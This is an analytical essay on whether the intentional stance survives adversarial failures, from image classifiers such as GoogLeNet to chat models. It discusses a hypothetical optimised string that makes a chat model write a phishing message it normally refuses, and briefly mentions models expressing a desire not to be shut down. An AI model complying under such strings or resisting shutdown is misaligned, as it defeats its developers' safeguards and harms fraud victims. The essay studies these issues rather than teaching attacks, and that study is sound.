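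One reply is that believers don't have to cope with everything new. Dennett requires their beliefs to be true only "normally". He argues that a capacity for belief would have had no survival value unless it produced mostly true beliefs. Survival value depends on the circumstances in which creatures actually live, which suggests that those are the normal ones. A creature whose beliefs are mostly true there meets the condition, however many errors an experimenter produces in a laboratory. Dennett doesn't discuss such errors, but his argument gives no reason to count them. By analogy, the circumstances that matter for GoogLeNet are pictures like those it was trained on.

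GoogLeNet also classifies many new images correctly. If a photograph from outside its training set shows a different panda, from another angle and in another light, the network will usually still name the animal. Within the limit, then, "it names the animal" predicts answers that nobody has yet observed, which a record of past answers could not do. The mouse's fifth step was supposed to show this kind of prediction.

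Limiting a description in terms of beliefs and goals to some inputs is more defensible for some failures than for others. People still credit someone with a belief after a mistake in strange conditions, if those conditions affect the task. A driver who misses a turning in fog still knows the way home. But the changes to the altered picture of a panda don't affect which animal it shows. A description that makes an exception for it has to exclude one picture and keep another that looks identical.

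The exceptions are also mixed in with the inputs for which the description holds, whereas the exceptions to Newton's mechanics lie beyond a border. Ford and colleagues calculate that, if the boundary of the error region is flat, a network can label nearly all noisy copies of a picture correctly even though an error lies very close to the original. If real networks are roughly like this, the description holds for almost all ordinary pictures, but every region of them contains scattered exceptions that look just like the pictures around them.

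A limit that excludes the altered panda can depend on where a picture came from, but not on what it looks like. "GoogLeNet names the animal in photographs that people take for ordinary reasons" is a claim about a source of pictures, and anyone can test it on new photographs from that source. GoogLeNet may still get some of these photographs wrong, since ordinary JPEG compression can cause errors too. And a person who receives a picture with no record of its origin can't tell whether the description applies to it.

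## How can the limits of such a description be set without excusing every failure?

When Dennett introduced intentional systems in 1971, he required only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system explain and predict its behaviour "at least sometimes". So the description "GoogLeNet names the animal" doesn't have to hold for every possible picture. But anyone who can declare any failure out of range can defend any description. A clock stopped at ten past four would count as telling the right time if every other time of day were out of range. Likewise, if the description of GoogLeNet covers everything except the pictures it gets wrong, no picture could count against it.

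An observer can also excuse every failure without setting any limit, by choosing a strange enough goal.

### A goal that fits whatever the system does

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) let an observer ascribe a world and a goal to a system together. The observer imagines an environment that receives the system's outputs, sends inputs back, and registers at each step whether the system has succeeded. The system doesn't have to be able to detect its successes. The system is optimal if no other system would have a better chance of succeeding at least once. The imagined environment may be nothing like the real one, because it represents what the observer takes the system to "believe".

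*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that any deterministic system, meaning one that never chooses at random, is the only optimal system for some environment. The proof builds the environment from the system's own behaviour. At every step, the environment sends a random input to whatever system is placed in it. It also grants success with a probability of three quarters, as long as that system has always behaved exactly as the original system would. After the first departure, it never grants success again. The original system is certain to succeed sooner or later. Any other system might depart from the required behaviour before its first success, so it does worse.

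Suppose there are only four possible pictures, and a classifier labels three correctly but answers "gibbon" to the fourth, the altered panda. A corrected copy differs only in answering "panda" to the fourth. In the environment built for the original classifier, the original always succeeds and the corrected copy fails about 2 percent of the time. Under this interpretation, "gibbon" was the right answer and the corrected copy errs. The same construction works for any deterministic network and any adversarial input.

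This interpretation cannot rely on inputs that the system supposedly thinks impossible. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an environment has only one optimal system, every input must have some chance of occurring at each step while that system acts. Otherwise, another system could respond differently to an input that could not occur and do equally well.

A system that chooses at random is never the only optimal one, because it amounts to a mixture of deterministic systems, and at least one of those does as well as the mixture. But it can be the only optimal one if the comparison includes only systems with limited abilities. In one example, a driver with no memory wants to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits. The driver will fail by always turning off or always driving on. Tossing a fair coin at each exit works one time in four, which is the best such a driver can do.

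McGregor and colleagues don't recommend explaining a system's behavior by saying it believes it must act exactly as it does. They suspect that such an explanation "will rarely if ever be fruitful" for a real agent. Their theory determines which ascriptions are consistent, but they say it offers no way to tell which are better. They think limits on what a system can compute may provide one. They also acknowledge leaving out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others.

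A blog post, *The Intentional Stance* (2014), argues that Dennett isn't entitled to this idea, because he can't appeal to objective constraints that rule out his lectern if having beliefs is just a matter of whether someone can successfully treat a system as having them. But Dennett's later account of patterns does provide such a constraint, because the number of bits a description saves isn't up to the people who choose to use it.

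### What an excuse costs

In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett explains why naming his bar-code frames is not an efficient way to describe them. Sending only the name "F" seems much shorter than sending 900 bits, but the receiver must know which frame the name stands for. A general system needs a name for each of the 2 to the power of 900 possible frames of 900 dots, so some names would take 900 bits. Dennett concludes that proper names are the least efficient way to express a generalisation, as in "Alf is tall and Bill is tall and …".

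"GoogLeNet wants to do whatever GoogLeNet does" uses a name in this way. The sentence is short, but a receiver can't predict anything from it without already having the network's weights or a table of its answers.

Stating the limits of a description also makes it longer. Suppose someone records GoogLeNet's answers to a million pictures, and 10,000 of them are wrong. Marking the wrong answers as noise takes about 81,000 bits. Listing those 10,000 pictures as cases where the description doesn't apply would also take about 81,000 bits, because it is the same list.

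The list also doesn't help with the next million pictures. A limit that excludes the altered panda wherever it appears has to specify the picture itself, which takes about 1.2 million bits (150,528 numbers of 8 bits each). Even with the original photograph available, recording whether each number went up or down takes about 150,000 bits. Both descriptions are far longer than the one wrong answer they would excuse, which takes about 10 bits to record.

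A general limit can be far cheaper. If all 10,000 failures came from one sender and the record includes the senders, "except pictures from this sender" might take 100 bits. (With either kind of limit, anyone who also wants GoogLeNet's answers to the excluded pictures must list them separately.)

Attributing far-fetched beliefs makes a description less efficient for a similar reason. Someone who says that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates must then explain why she had that fantasy, and then explain the explanation. Dennett calls this a "Pickwickian explosion". Each added belief lengthens the description but accounts for only one event.

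Counting bits isn't enough, however. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person's behaviour into a goal and a "planner", which turns the goal into actions and contains all the person's biases. Many different pairs produce the same behaviour, and one might hope that the shortest pair would be the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three silly pairs are always about as short as any pair can be:

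- a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the goal, with no goal at all;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward for doing exactly what the person does;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a penalty for doing exactly what the person does.

The proof starts from the fact that any pair can be run as a program to produce the behaviour. A few more lines of code turn that behaviour into one of the silly pairs, so a silly pair is at most those few lines longer than the shortest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that the sensible pair is longer, since it must specify exactly how strong each bias is.

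Every sensible description of a system's goal and how it pursues that goal has a counterpart of about the same length with the opposite goal. For example, GoogLeNet may be trying to name animals correctly and be good at it, or it may be trying to misname them and be very bad at it. Both descriptions give the same predictions, so no bet on its behaviour can decide between them. Dennett would choose the first because he starts by assuming that the system is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because nobody can derive them from observations alone.

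The result doesn't refute Dennett's standard, because it assumes an observer who already knows the whole behaviour and wants to reproduce it exactly. Dennett's observers know only some of the behaviour, tolerate errors and try to predict what comes next. For them, "It names the animal" can serve as a description of GoogLeNet, and it is much shorter than any exact account because it leaves out the errors. But the result does show that a short description may be useless to someone who doesn't yet know the answers. A limit on the description may be useless to that person too.

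### Three tests for a limit

First, a limit should be short to state. This rules out lists of failures, which cost as much as the noise they replace.

Second, people should be able to apply the limit before they see or calculate the system's output. The limit "except the pictures it gets wrong" is short, but Jones can't use it to turn down a bet, because he has to decide before he knows the result.

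Third, the limit should hold for inputs that were not used to set it. If all the failures in a small record happened on Tuesdays, "except on Tuesdays" would be short and easy to apply in advance, but the pattern would probably be a coincidence. One can test this by fixing the limit and then collecting more answers on Tuesdays and on other days.

Dennett's creature that reasons badly only about the weather passes all three tests. An observer can state the exception in a few words, recognise a question about the weather before the creature responds, and expect the exception to hold tomorrow.

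The stopped clock also passes these tests. The limit "at ten past four" is short, someone with a working watch can apply it, and it will hold every day. But the clock has only one reading to get right within this limit, so "it tells the time" predicts no more than "its hands don't move". A description must therefore also add to what we could predict without it, within its limit. Within a limit that covers many photographs, "GoogLeNet names the animal" saves nearly 10 bits per photograph if the network is right 99 percent of the time.

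### Three limits for an image classifier

The most obvious proposal is that the description holds for pictures like the training data. What this excludes depends on what "like" means. If it means having similar pixel values, the altered panda is well inside the limit, because it is closer to an ordinary photograph than two photographs of pandas usually are to each other. The proposal works better if "like" means "from the same source". Developers already test this version when they measure a network's accuracy on photographs they collected with the training set but kept out of training. This version predicts an average error rate for pictures from that source, but nothing about pictures from elsewhere.

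The second limit is Millikan's normal conditions, which depend on why a mechanism succeeded in the past, not on how closely new inputs resemble old ones. Suppose GoogLeNet learned to recognise gibbons partly by a faint texture, so that its success depended on the texture appearing with gibbons. A new type of camera that preserved this connection would leave conditions normal, even if its pictures looked unlike any in the training set. Conditions would be abnormal for the altered panda picture if it had the texture but showed no gibbon.

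This limit explains the failure better than the first does, but it is harder to use. Nobody can state the relevant conditions briefly until they understand how the network works, and then they need instruments to check a picture for the texture. People may also be tempted to define the conditions as whatever the network copes with, which would make them useless as a limit. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the related idea of treating people's apparent irrationality as rational in some "ancestral" set of environments, given limited powers of calculation. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and object that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

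Some altered pictures, like Nakkiran's, exploit accidents of one network's weights instead of a texture that occurs in photographs. But a network probably succeeds on ordinary photographs partly because their small variations have nothing to do with its weights. An attacker breaks this condition by making changes that depend on the weights.

That suggests a third limit, which excludes pictures found by a search against this model. This limit can be stated briefly and requires no theory of textures. It also fits a passage from "True Believers", quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, where Dennett says that the patterns we describe as beliefs and desires impose themselves on human affairs by "absorbing physical perturbations and variations that might as well be considered random". A change calculated from a network's weights is not effectively random in this way.

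The limit has to exclude every input that the search for adversarial inputs produces, including those the network still reads correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues' first digit network read 10.6 percent of their altered digits correctly. An observer who excludes only the other 89.4 percent is again excluding whatever the network gets wrong.

"Search" should also include choosing among ordinary photographs. Someone could run a thousand pictures of pandas through GoogLeNet and pass on only the ten that it mislabels. Nobody has altered these pictures, but the description would still fail for all ten. Attackers can also search against a different network, as Zhang and colleagues did. A better version therefore covers only pictures that people chose without using the weights or outputs of this model or a similar one. "Similar" is a little vague, and applying this version requires a record of how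 people chose the pictures.

Adversarial training, which adds altered pictures to the training set with the correct labels, changes what each limit covers.

| Limit | Short to state? | Usable before the answer? | Holds for new pictures? | Effect of adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same source as the training data | yes | with a record of the source | on average | takes in pictures altered in the same way |
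| Normal conditions | after someone explains the mechanism | with instruments | probably, if the explanation is right | takes in attacks that shaped the weights |
| Not chosen by a search | yes | with a record of how people chose them | mostly, apart from ordinary errors | unchanged, but may exclude pictures the network now handles |

Before adversarial training, the error rate on the altered digits was 89.4 percent, almost the same as random guessing, so the description "it names the digit" saved practically nothing. After training, the error rate was 17.9 percent, and the description saved about 2.1 of the 3.32 bits per digit, assuming that the errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels. An observer who still excluded the altered digits would miss a pattern that now exists.

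The wider limit also means the observer must account for more errors, because the network's remaining failures on altered digits now fall inside it. The description may therefore have become noisier even though the network has improved.

Adversarial training doesn't extend the limits equally in every direction. Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network, for example, did poorly on heavy random noise. A description of what such a network can handle should therefore name the kind of attack used in training.

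### When opponents are part of the job

In Dennett's chess example, the person predicting the computer is also trying to beat it. A good opponent looks for positions that the program handles badly. If the description of the program as trying to win applied only when nobody was looking for its weaknesses, it would not apply to most serious games.

Which limits are reasonable depends partly on the goal the observer ascribes to the system. A chess program has to cope with an opponent to win, but naming the animal in a photograph doesn't normally require a classifier to cope with someone who has used its weights to calculate changes to the image. An observer can therefore fairly exclude such changes when GoogLeNet is sorting holiday pictures.

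Suppose a website uses the same network to filter out banned images. People will try to get such images past the filter. If the observer says the filter's goal is to keep banned images off the site, attacks are part of its normal conditions, and excluding them would leave out the cases that matter most. The observer can still say that the network names what unaltered pictures show. Both descriptions concern the same weights, but an adversarial failure counts against the first because that description also covers attacks.

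Normal conditions can also include opponents for historical reasons. Many animals evolved among predators, so being hunted is one of the conditions in which their defences have worked. A network trained without attacks has no such history, even if its owner uses it as a filter. Its normal conditions exclude attacks, although its job includes handling them. Its failure under attack can therefore be excused, but that gives the owner no reason to rely on the network.

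### Comparing goals with mechanisms

An observer can ask whether a goal or a mechanism better explains the behaviour seen so far, without setting a limit first. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use Bayes' rule to make this comparison. They call a system a "device" if the observer describes it by the output it gives for each input, and an "agent" if the observer describes it by a goal it pursues. They ignore the design stance, so the choice is between these two.

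The observer starts by giving both hypotheses a probability of one half. If *D* is the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, under all the device descriptions together, and *A* is the same for the agent descriptions, then

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

At each step, an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε. A few mistakes therefore make the agent hypothesis less likely without ruling it out.

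Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device's next move depended on its last move and whatever was in the square ahead. Behaviour takes more bits to describe under a hypothesis that makes it less probable. Some of their results can be converted into bits and compared with listing the moves directly, which takes 2 bits per move.

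| What the triangle did | Bits to list the moves | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Went in circles for 25 steps | 50 | 26 | 54 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 132 | 121 | 104 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 200 | 204 | 208 |

The circling triangle is clearly a device. The odds are nearly 100,000 to 1 that the slow one is an agent, despite its detours. The random moves are like Dennett's frame F, since neither description is shorter than the list of moves.

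The result can depend on which goals the observer allows. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Describing this took 93 bits when treating the triangle as a device, 133 bits when treating it as an agent that had to keep one goal, but only 44 bits when treating it as an agent that could change its goal.

McGregor and colleagues say that their theorem calls this approach into question, because if every deterministic system is optimal for some goal, agents and devices may not be different kinds of thing. Orseau and colleagues have a partial answer. Their experiments allowed only four goals, and for the general case they suggest giving longer goals a lower starting probability. The goal of doing exactly what the triangle does would then start with a low probability, because stating it requires stating the triangle's behaviour. But the observer still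 chooses the starting probabilities, and Orseau and colleagues accept that their definition of agency is relative to the observer.

The result also depends on which runs the observer sees. A triangle that just follows walls might look like an agent if every run started where the wall led straight to a balloon. Someone who moved the starting point could expose it as a device, much as an attacker picks the picture that makes a classifier fail.

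The mechanical description of a large network starts at a great disadvantage because it is so long. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the move-proposing part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Describing it mechanically would take a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short. Suppose that GoogLeNet's weights take 100 million bits to write down and then predict every answer exactly. On ordinary photographs with 1 percent errors, "it names the animal" takes about 0.18 bits per answer, mostly to record the errors, so the weights become the shorter description only after about 550 million photographs. If every picture is adversarial and 90 percent of the answers are wrong, it takes about 9.4 bits per answer, and the weights become shorter after about 11 million pictures.

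Most observers will see a mixture of adversarial and ordinary pictures, and the method that lets an agent change its goal can also be used to count the bits needed to move in and out of a limit. Suppose a description can switch between "it names the animal" and "no prediction", and that each answer takes 10 bits to record under "no prediction". After a million pictures, recording a switch takes about 21 bits, so switching to "no prediction" and back takes 42. If the observer allows for 1 percent errors, recording one wrong answer as noise takes about 17 bits. A run of 1,000 adversarial pictures that all succeed would take about 16,600 bits as noise, but only about 10,000 if the description switches to "no prediction" for the whole run. For a single altered panda among ordinary photographs, switching there and back and recording the answer would take 52 bits, so without a record of where the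 picture came from, counting the answer as noise takes fewer bits.

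## What do adversarial inputs imply about the beliefs and goals of language models?

Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as writing a message that tricks people into revealing their passwords. Suppose a model declines this request in 995 of 1,000 ordinary wordings, but writes the message in 95 of 100 attempts when a particular optimised string is attached. The refusals suggest that the model has the goal of not helping with fraud. The responses to the string cast doubt on that goal, much as the altered panda image cast doubt on the claim that GoogLeNet recognises animals.

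A chat model gives an observer more evidence than GoogLeNet does, because it can explain an answer, ask a question or respond to a correction. Philosophers have written a lot about the beliefs and goals of chat models, often without mentioning adversarial inputs. What their views imply about the string depends on what they think has the beliefs and goals, and on how stable they think behaviour must be to show a belief or a goal.

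### Beliefs ascribed from behaviour

Dennett's position is a form of interpretationism. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretationists think that having beliefs and desires means behaving in ways that others can interpret as rational, given those beliefs and desires. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply such a view to ChatGPT.

In a comment on a blog post by pauldfr, Goldstein compares their view with geology. He says that whether tectonic plates exist depends on whether the best geological theory includes them, which depends on whether they help explain what geologists observe. Psychologists observe behaviour, so a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the best theory of its behaviour includes them. Goldstein adds that this doesn't require structured representations inside the system, and that beliefs on this view are no more "as if" than tectonic plates.

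His comparison suggests how he could treat adversarial inputs, although his comment isn't about them. Some earthquakes happen far from any plate boundary, but geologists still believe in plates because no theory without them explains as much. Likewise, the optimised string is evidence against the model having the goal only if a theory without the goal explains the model's behaviour better overall, including the 995 refusals.

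*AI Wellbeing* compares interpretationism with dispositionalism. A disposition is what a thing would do in given circumstances, so a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Dispositionalists ask whether a system's "total set of behavioral dispositions" is that of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. That set includes how the model would respond to adversarial strings nobody has found yet, so an undiscovered weakness counts as much as a known one. But neither view has to require that every disposition fit the beliefs and desires attributed to the system. For example, a careful driver wants to avoid accidents even though she would drive badly after three sleepless nights.

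An online essay, *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, argues that Dennett's intentional stance is the best available tool for explaining what language models do. It argues that knowing a model consists of layers and runs on graphics cards makes hardly any difference to someone prompting it. This is plausible for ordinary conversations, but the essay doesn't discuss adversarial inputs. There, the details of the network make a large difference because attackers use them to find adversarial strings.

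Someone could also deny that language models have any beliefs or goals. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that models resemble photocopiers, which transmit information but can't create new content. If that is right, the refusals never showed a goal, and the string isn't evidence about goals either. Lederman and Mahowald partly defend the idea, arguing that even new text may inherit its meaning from text that people wrote. But they think it is hard to reconcile with cases in which a model seems to refer to something new.

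### A network, a role or a conversation

In the example, the refusals came in separate conversations with the same network. Someone who says "the model" has a goal might mean either the network or whatever took part in one of the conversations.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. He calls it a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", terms that let people ascribe such states from behaviour without deciding whether they are real beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates that Chalmers considers: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual copy spread over several machines, and the thread that connects the steps of one conversation. Goldstein also treats each conversation as its own agent, and thinks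 it is a mistake to look for a single set of beliefs and desires for the whole model.

The same weights produce every conversation, so even if each conversation is a different agent, all of these agents have the same disposition to fail. If someone had added the optimised string to one of the 995 conversations in which the model declined, it would probably have written the fraudulent message there too. The one failure is therefore evidence about the other agents as well, and counting them separately does not rescue the claim that they have the goal. Congdon thinks that asking what we are talking to leads to a dead end, and for this example the complaint is partly justified.

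In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) instead suggest that we see a chat model as playing a character. We can then use familiar words such as "believes" and "wants" without ascribing to the network human characteristics it lacks. According to a footnote in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), the idea of role play lets us use such language "with a degree of impunity".

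If the goal of not helping with fraud belongs to the character, the string may have made the network stop playing that character without changing the character's goal. Hamlet still wants revenge if the actor playing him walks off the stage. If the network did change roles, the change should affect more than one answer. The model might also change its tone, contradict what it said about itself earlier, or agree to other things the first character would have declined. If it writes the fraudulent message but otherwise behaves as before, a change of role explains little. Even if the character still has the goal, a bank that relies on the network to refuse has no protection once the network plays a different character.

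### How stable does the behaviour have to be?

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a rough standard for beliefs. If a model consistently gives the same answer to a question, this suggests that it has a belief, whether true or false. If its answer depends on the prompt's wording, it seems to have no stable belief. He compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people, and suggests that such a model may have beliefs only relative to a context.

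Chalmers doesn't mention adversarial inputs or say how much a model's answers can vary before it no longer counts as having a belief. If one prompt that changes the answer were enough to rule out a stable belief, language models would have almost no stable beliefs, and neither would people who give way to leading questions. The model in the example refuses in 995 of 1,000 wordings, which puts it close to the stable end of his scale, and the adversarial string shows only that it isn't completely stable.

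His paper also describes a test that doesn't rely on counting answers, in which researchers changed part of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The changed model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as we would expect if its belief had changed. But when the researchers gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome could name the city given the tower and the tower given the city, so Chalmers doubts that the researchers had found a robust representation of the fact.

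Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for when something inside a language model is enough like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Uniformity matters most for adversarial inputs. If a method of reading beliefs from a model's internal activity works for geography but fails for medicine, it may have picked up something about geography texts instead of what the model represents as true. One could also test whether the method still works when the input contains an adversarial string. Use is a separate criterion, because the string could leave a representation intact but stop it from affecting what the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise examine internal representations and dispositions to act separately.

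Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further on examples of good responses and on people's judgments of which responses are better, to make it helpful, honest and harmless. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that this further training produces only "shallow behavioral dispositions". It steers the model towards safe responses to particular prompts, but doesn't give it a general way to handle prompts where being helpful conflicts with being harmless. He thinks most adversarial attacks exploit such conflicts.

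People face the same conflicts between norms as language models and sometimes fall for the same tricks. Millière draws on research into moral psychology and confidence tricks to argue that people generally resist better because they can stop and ask which norm matters more in the situation. He thinks training models to reason at length before answering hasn't solved the problem.

His argument fits a misleading story better than an unreadable string, because a careful reader can think through a story, but deliberating about gibberish wouldn't help much. One could reply that the string makes the model favor helpfulness over harmlessness, but that reply needs evidence that the model was weighing the two.

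Millière's conclusion also leaves the question of goals open. He describes alignment only in terms of behaviour, to avoid taking a position on what it would mean for a model to have values. A shallow disposition to refuse might not be a goal at all, or it might be a goal that the model has only in familiar circumstances.

### Errors when nobody is attacking

A language model normally chooses each token at random, with probabilities that depend on its scores, so it can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error comes from this kind of inconsistency. They took at least 30 answers to each question in most of their experiments, using a different random seed each time. For two multiple-choice exams, they also changed the worked examples that came before the question. They divided the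 error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the errors are entirely consistent and 1 if they are entirely inconsistent.

They calculated this in several ways and got similar results. The version based on squared distances is the easiest to work out by hand. Each answer becomes a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and the error is the average squared distance from the correct list. Suppose a question has four options, A is right, and a model answers it 30 times.

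| Answers in 30 attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B every time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 15 times, B 15 times | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A 15 times, B, C and D 5 times each | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 67% |
| A 27 times, B, C and D once each | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 93% |

A model can therefore err rarely even when variance accounts for a high share of its error. In the last row, the model is right nine times out of ten.

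Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several models from the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions, software repairs, and questions about how a model would behave in safety-relevant situations. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the result, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers that took longer than the median were less consistent but about as accurate.

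Among the Qwen3 models tested, which had up to 32 billion weights, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call this last trend noisy.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently nearly every time. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* points out that some prompts lead models to express a desire not to be shut down. One such answer is weak evidence of a goal if the next 29 might all be different.

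However, inconsistency doesn't show that a system has no goal. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. They also report a survey about humans, animals, organisations and AI models, in which people judged the more intelligent ones to be less coherent. The survey only records opinions, but we don't normally take incoherence in intelligent people as evidence that they have no goals.

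These experiments test repeated sampling more thoroughly than other kinds of ordinary variation. They varied the examples before a question but not the wording of the question. In separate work cited by Hägele and colleagues, Errica and colleagues (2025) proposed measures of how sensitive and how consistent models are when people change their prompts. Long sequences of actions in software repair are also only a rough guide to long conversations, because in a conversation a person keeps responding and may correct the model.

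Optimised inputs can make even current models do things they reliably refuse to do in ordinary use, and no known training method fully prevents this.

### Is a lapse the same kind of failure as the string?

The measure of inconsistency also applies to refusals. If a model should decline a request but complies with probability *p*, the squared-distance version gives an error of 2*p* and a variance of 2*p*(1 − *p*). Variance therefore accounts for a fraction 1 − *p* of the error.

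With the string attached, the model in the example complies in 95 of 100 attempts, so only 5 percent of its error comes from variance. Averaging several attempts wouldn't help. In a test with o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues found that combining *E* answers divided the variance by about *E* but left the bias unchanged.

The five failures among ordinary wordings are harder to classify. The model might have a half-percent chance of complying with any wording. In that case, 99.5 percent of its error comes from variance, and asking again would nearly always produce a refusal. Or it might always comply with those five wordings and always refuse the other 995, which would make all of its error bias. Both possibilities fit 995 refusals in 1,000 attempts, so someone has to repeat each wording many times to tell them apart.

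Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced models fail at complex tasks, the failures will often be inconsistent and serve no stable goal. Their forecast concerns inputs that nobody has optimised. An adversarial search selects inputs that make the model fail reliably, so the failures it finds can be systematic even if most ordinary ones aren't. A systematic failure doesn't mean that the model has its own goal that favours fraud, since the attacker chose the outcome.

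### Four descriptions of the same refusals

An observer could say that the model never had the goal of not helping with fraud and had only learned to decline requests that look a certain way. Harmless requests on the same subject would test this. If the model also declines to tell a customer how to recognise a message that tries to steal her password, it is probably responding to the subject and not to the harm. The observer could also look for other behaviour that the goal would explain, such as warning a user who is about to reply to such a message, or helping someone report one. Refusing, warning and helping to report have little in common except that they make fraud harder, so a model that does all three would meet Bennett's condition for ascribing a goal. The string alone would then be poor evidence that the model never had the goal.

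If the model has the goal with exceptions, its failures should look like lapses, which are rare, vary from one attempt to the next and usually disappear when someone asks again. The string works in 95 of 100 attempts, which is more regular than we would expect of lapses. But people also regularly act against a goal when another goal outweighs it, and Millière's account of conflicting norms suggests that a model might do the same. If the string makes helpfulness outweigh the goal, it should also make the model more willing to grant other requests that it normally declines, and it should work less well as the harm becomes more serious. If it works only for this request, a general conflict between norms is a poor explanation.

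The observer could instead limit the description to requests that people wrote without searching for wordings that work on this model or a similar one. As with GoogLeNet, the observer has to set the limit before seeing the new answers, and the limit has to exclude failed attacks as well as successful ones. The observer would then collect new requests from ordinary users, including some in other languages and some late in long conversations. A refusal rate that stayed near 99.5 percent would support the limit. If the model refused much less often in long conversations where nobody was attacking it, the limit would be in the wrong place, and the observer would need a narrower one or a different description.

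The remaining possibility is that the string misled the model about the request. The model might have taken the message to be a sample for staff training, in which case writing it wouldn't conflict with its goal. The rest of the conversation can provide evidence for this. A misled model might add notes on the warning signs or leave out a working link, and it should stop helping if the user then says the message is for a neighbour. A model that correctly describes the request as fraud and carries on was not misled about it. As with the chat models that mistook one picture for another, a false belief would explain what the model does next, but not why this string produced the belief.

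The model's own account of its reasons is weaker evidence. Chalmers cites findings that the reasoning a model writes out often gives false reasons for its answer. For the long term, he proposes "thought logging", a system that would list a model's goals and judgments as they occur. For the fraudulent message, such a log might show that the model judged the request harmless, or that it recognised the fraud and pursued some other goal.

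No such system exists yet, but Chalmers describes a more limited method that could help. Researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a second program, a probe, to identify the piece on a given square from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to indicate a white piece instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited a white piece. This suggests that the network was using the information to choose its moves, rather than merely containing it.

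Researchers could train a probe in the same way to detect whether a language model is treating a request as fraudulent. If the probe indicated "harmless" after the string was added, and changing the model's activity to "fraudulent" brought the refusals back, this would be evidence that the string had misled the model. If the probe indicated "fraudulent" but the model still wrote the message, the model would seem to have recognised the fraud without acting on it, rather than to have been misled. The probe's reading alone wouldn't be enough, because a probe trained on ordinary requests might be wrong about an optimised string.
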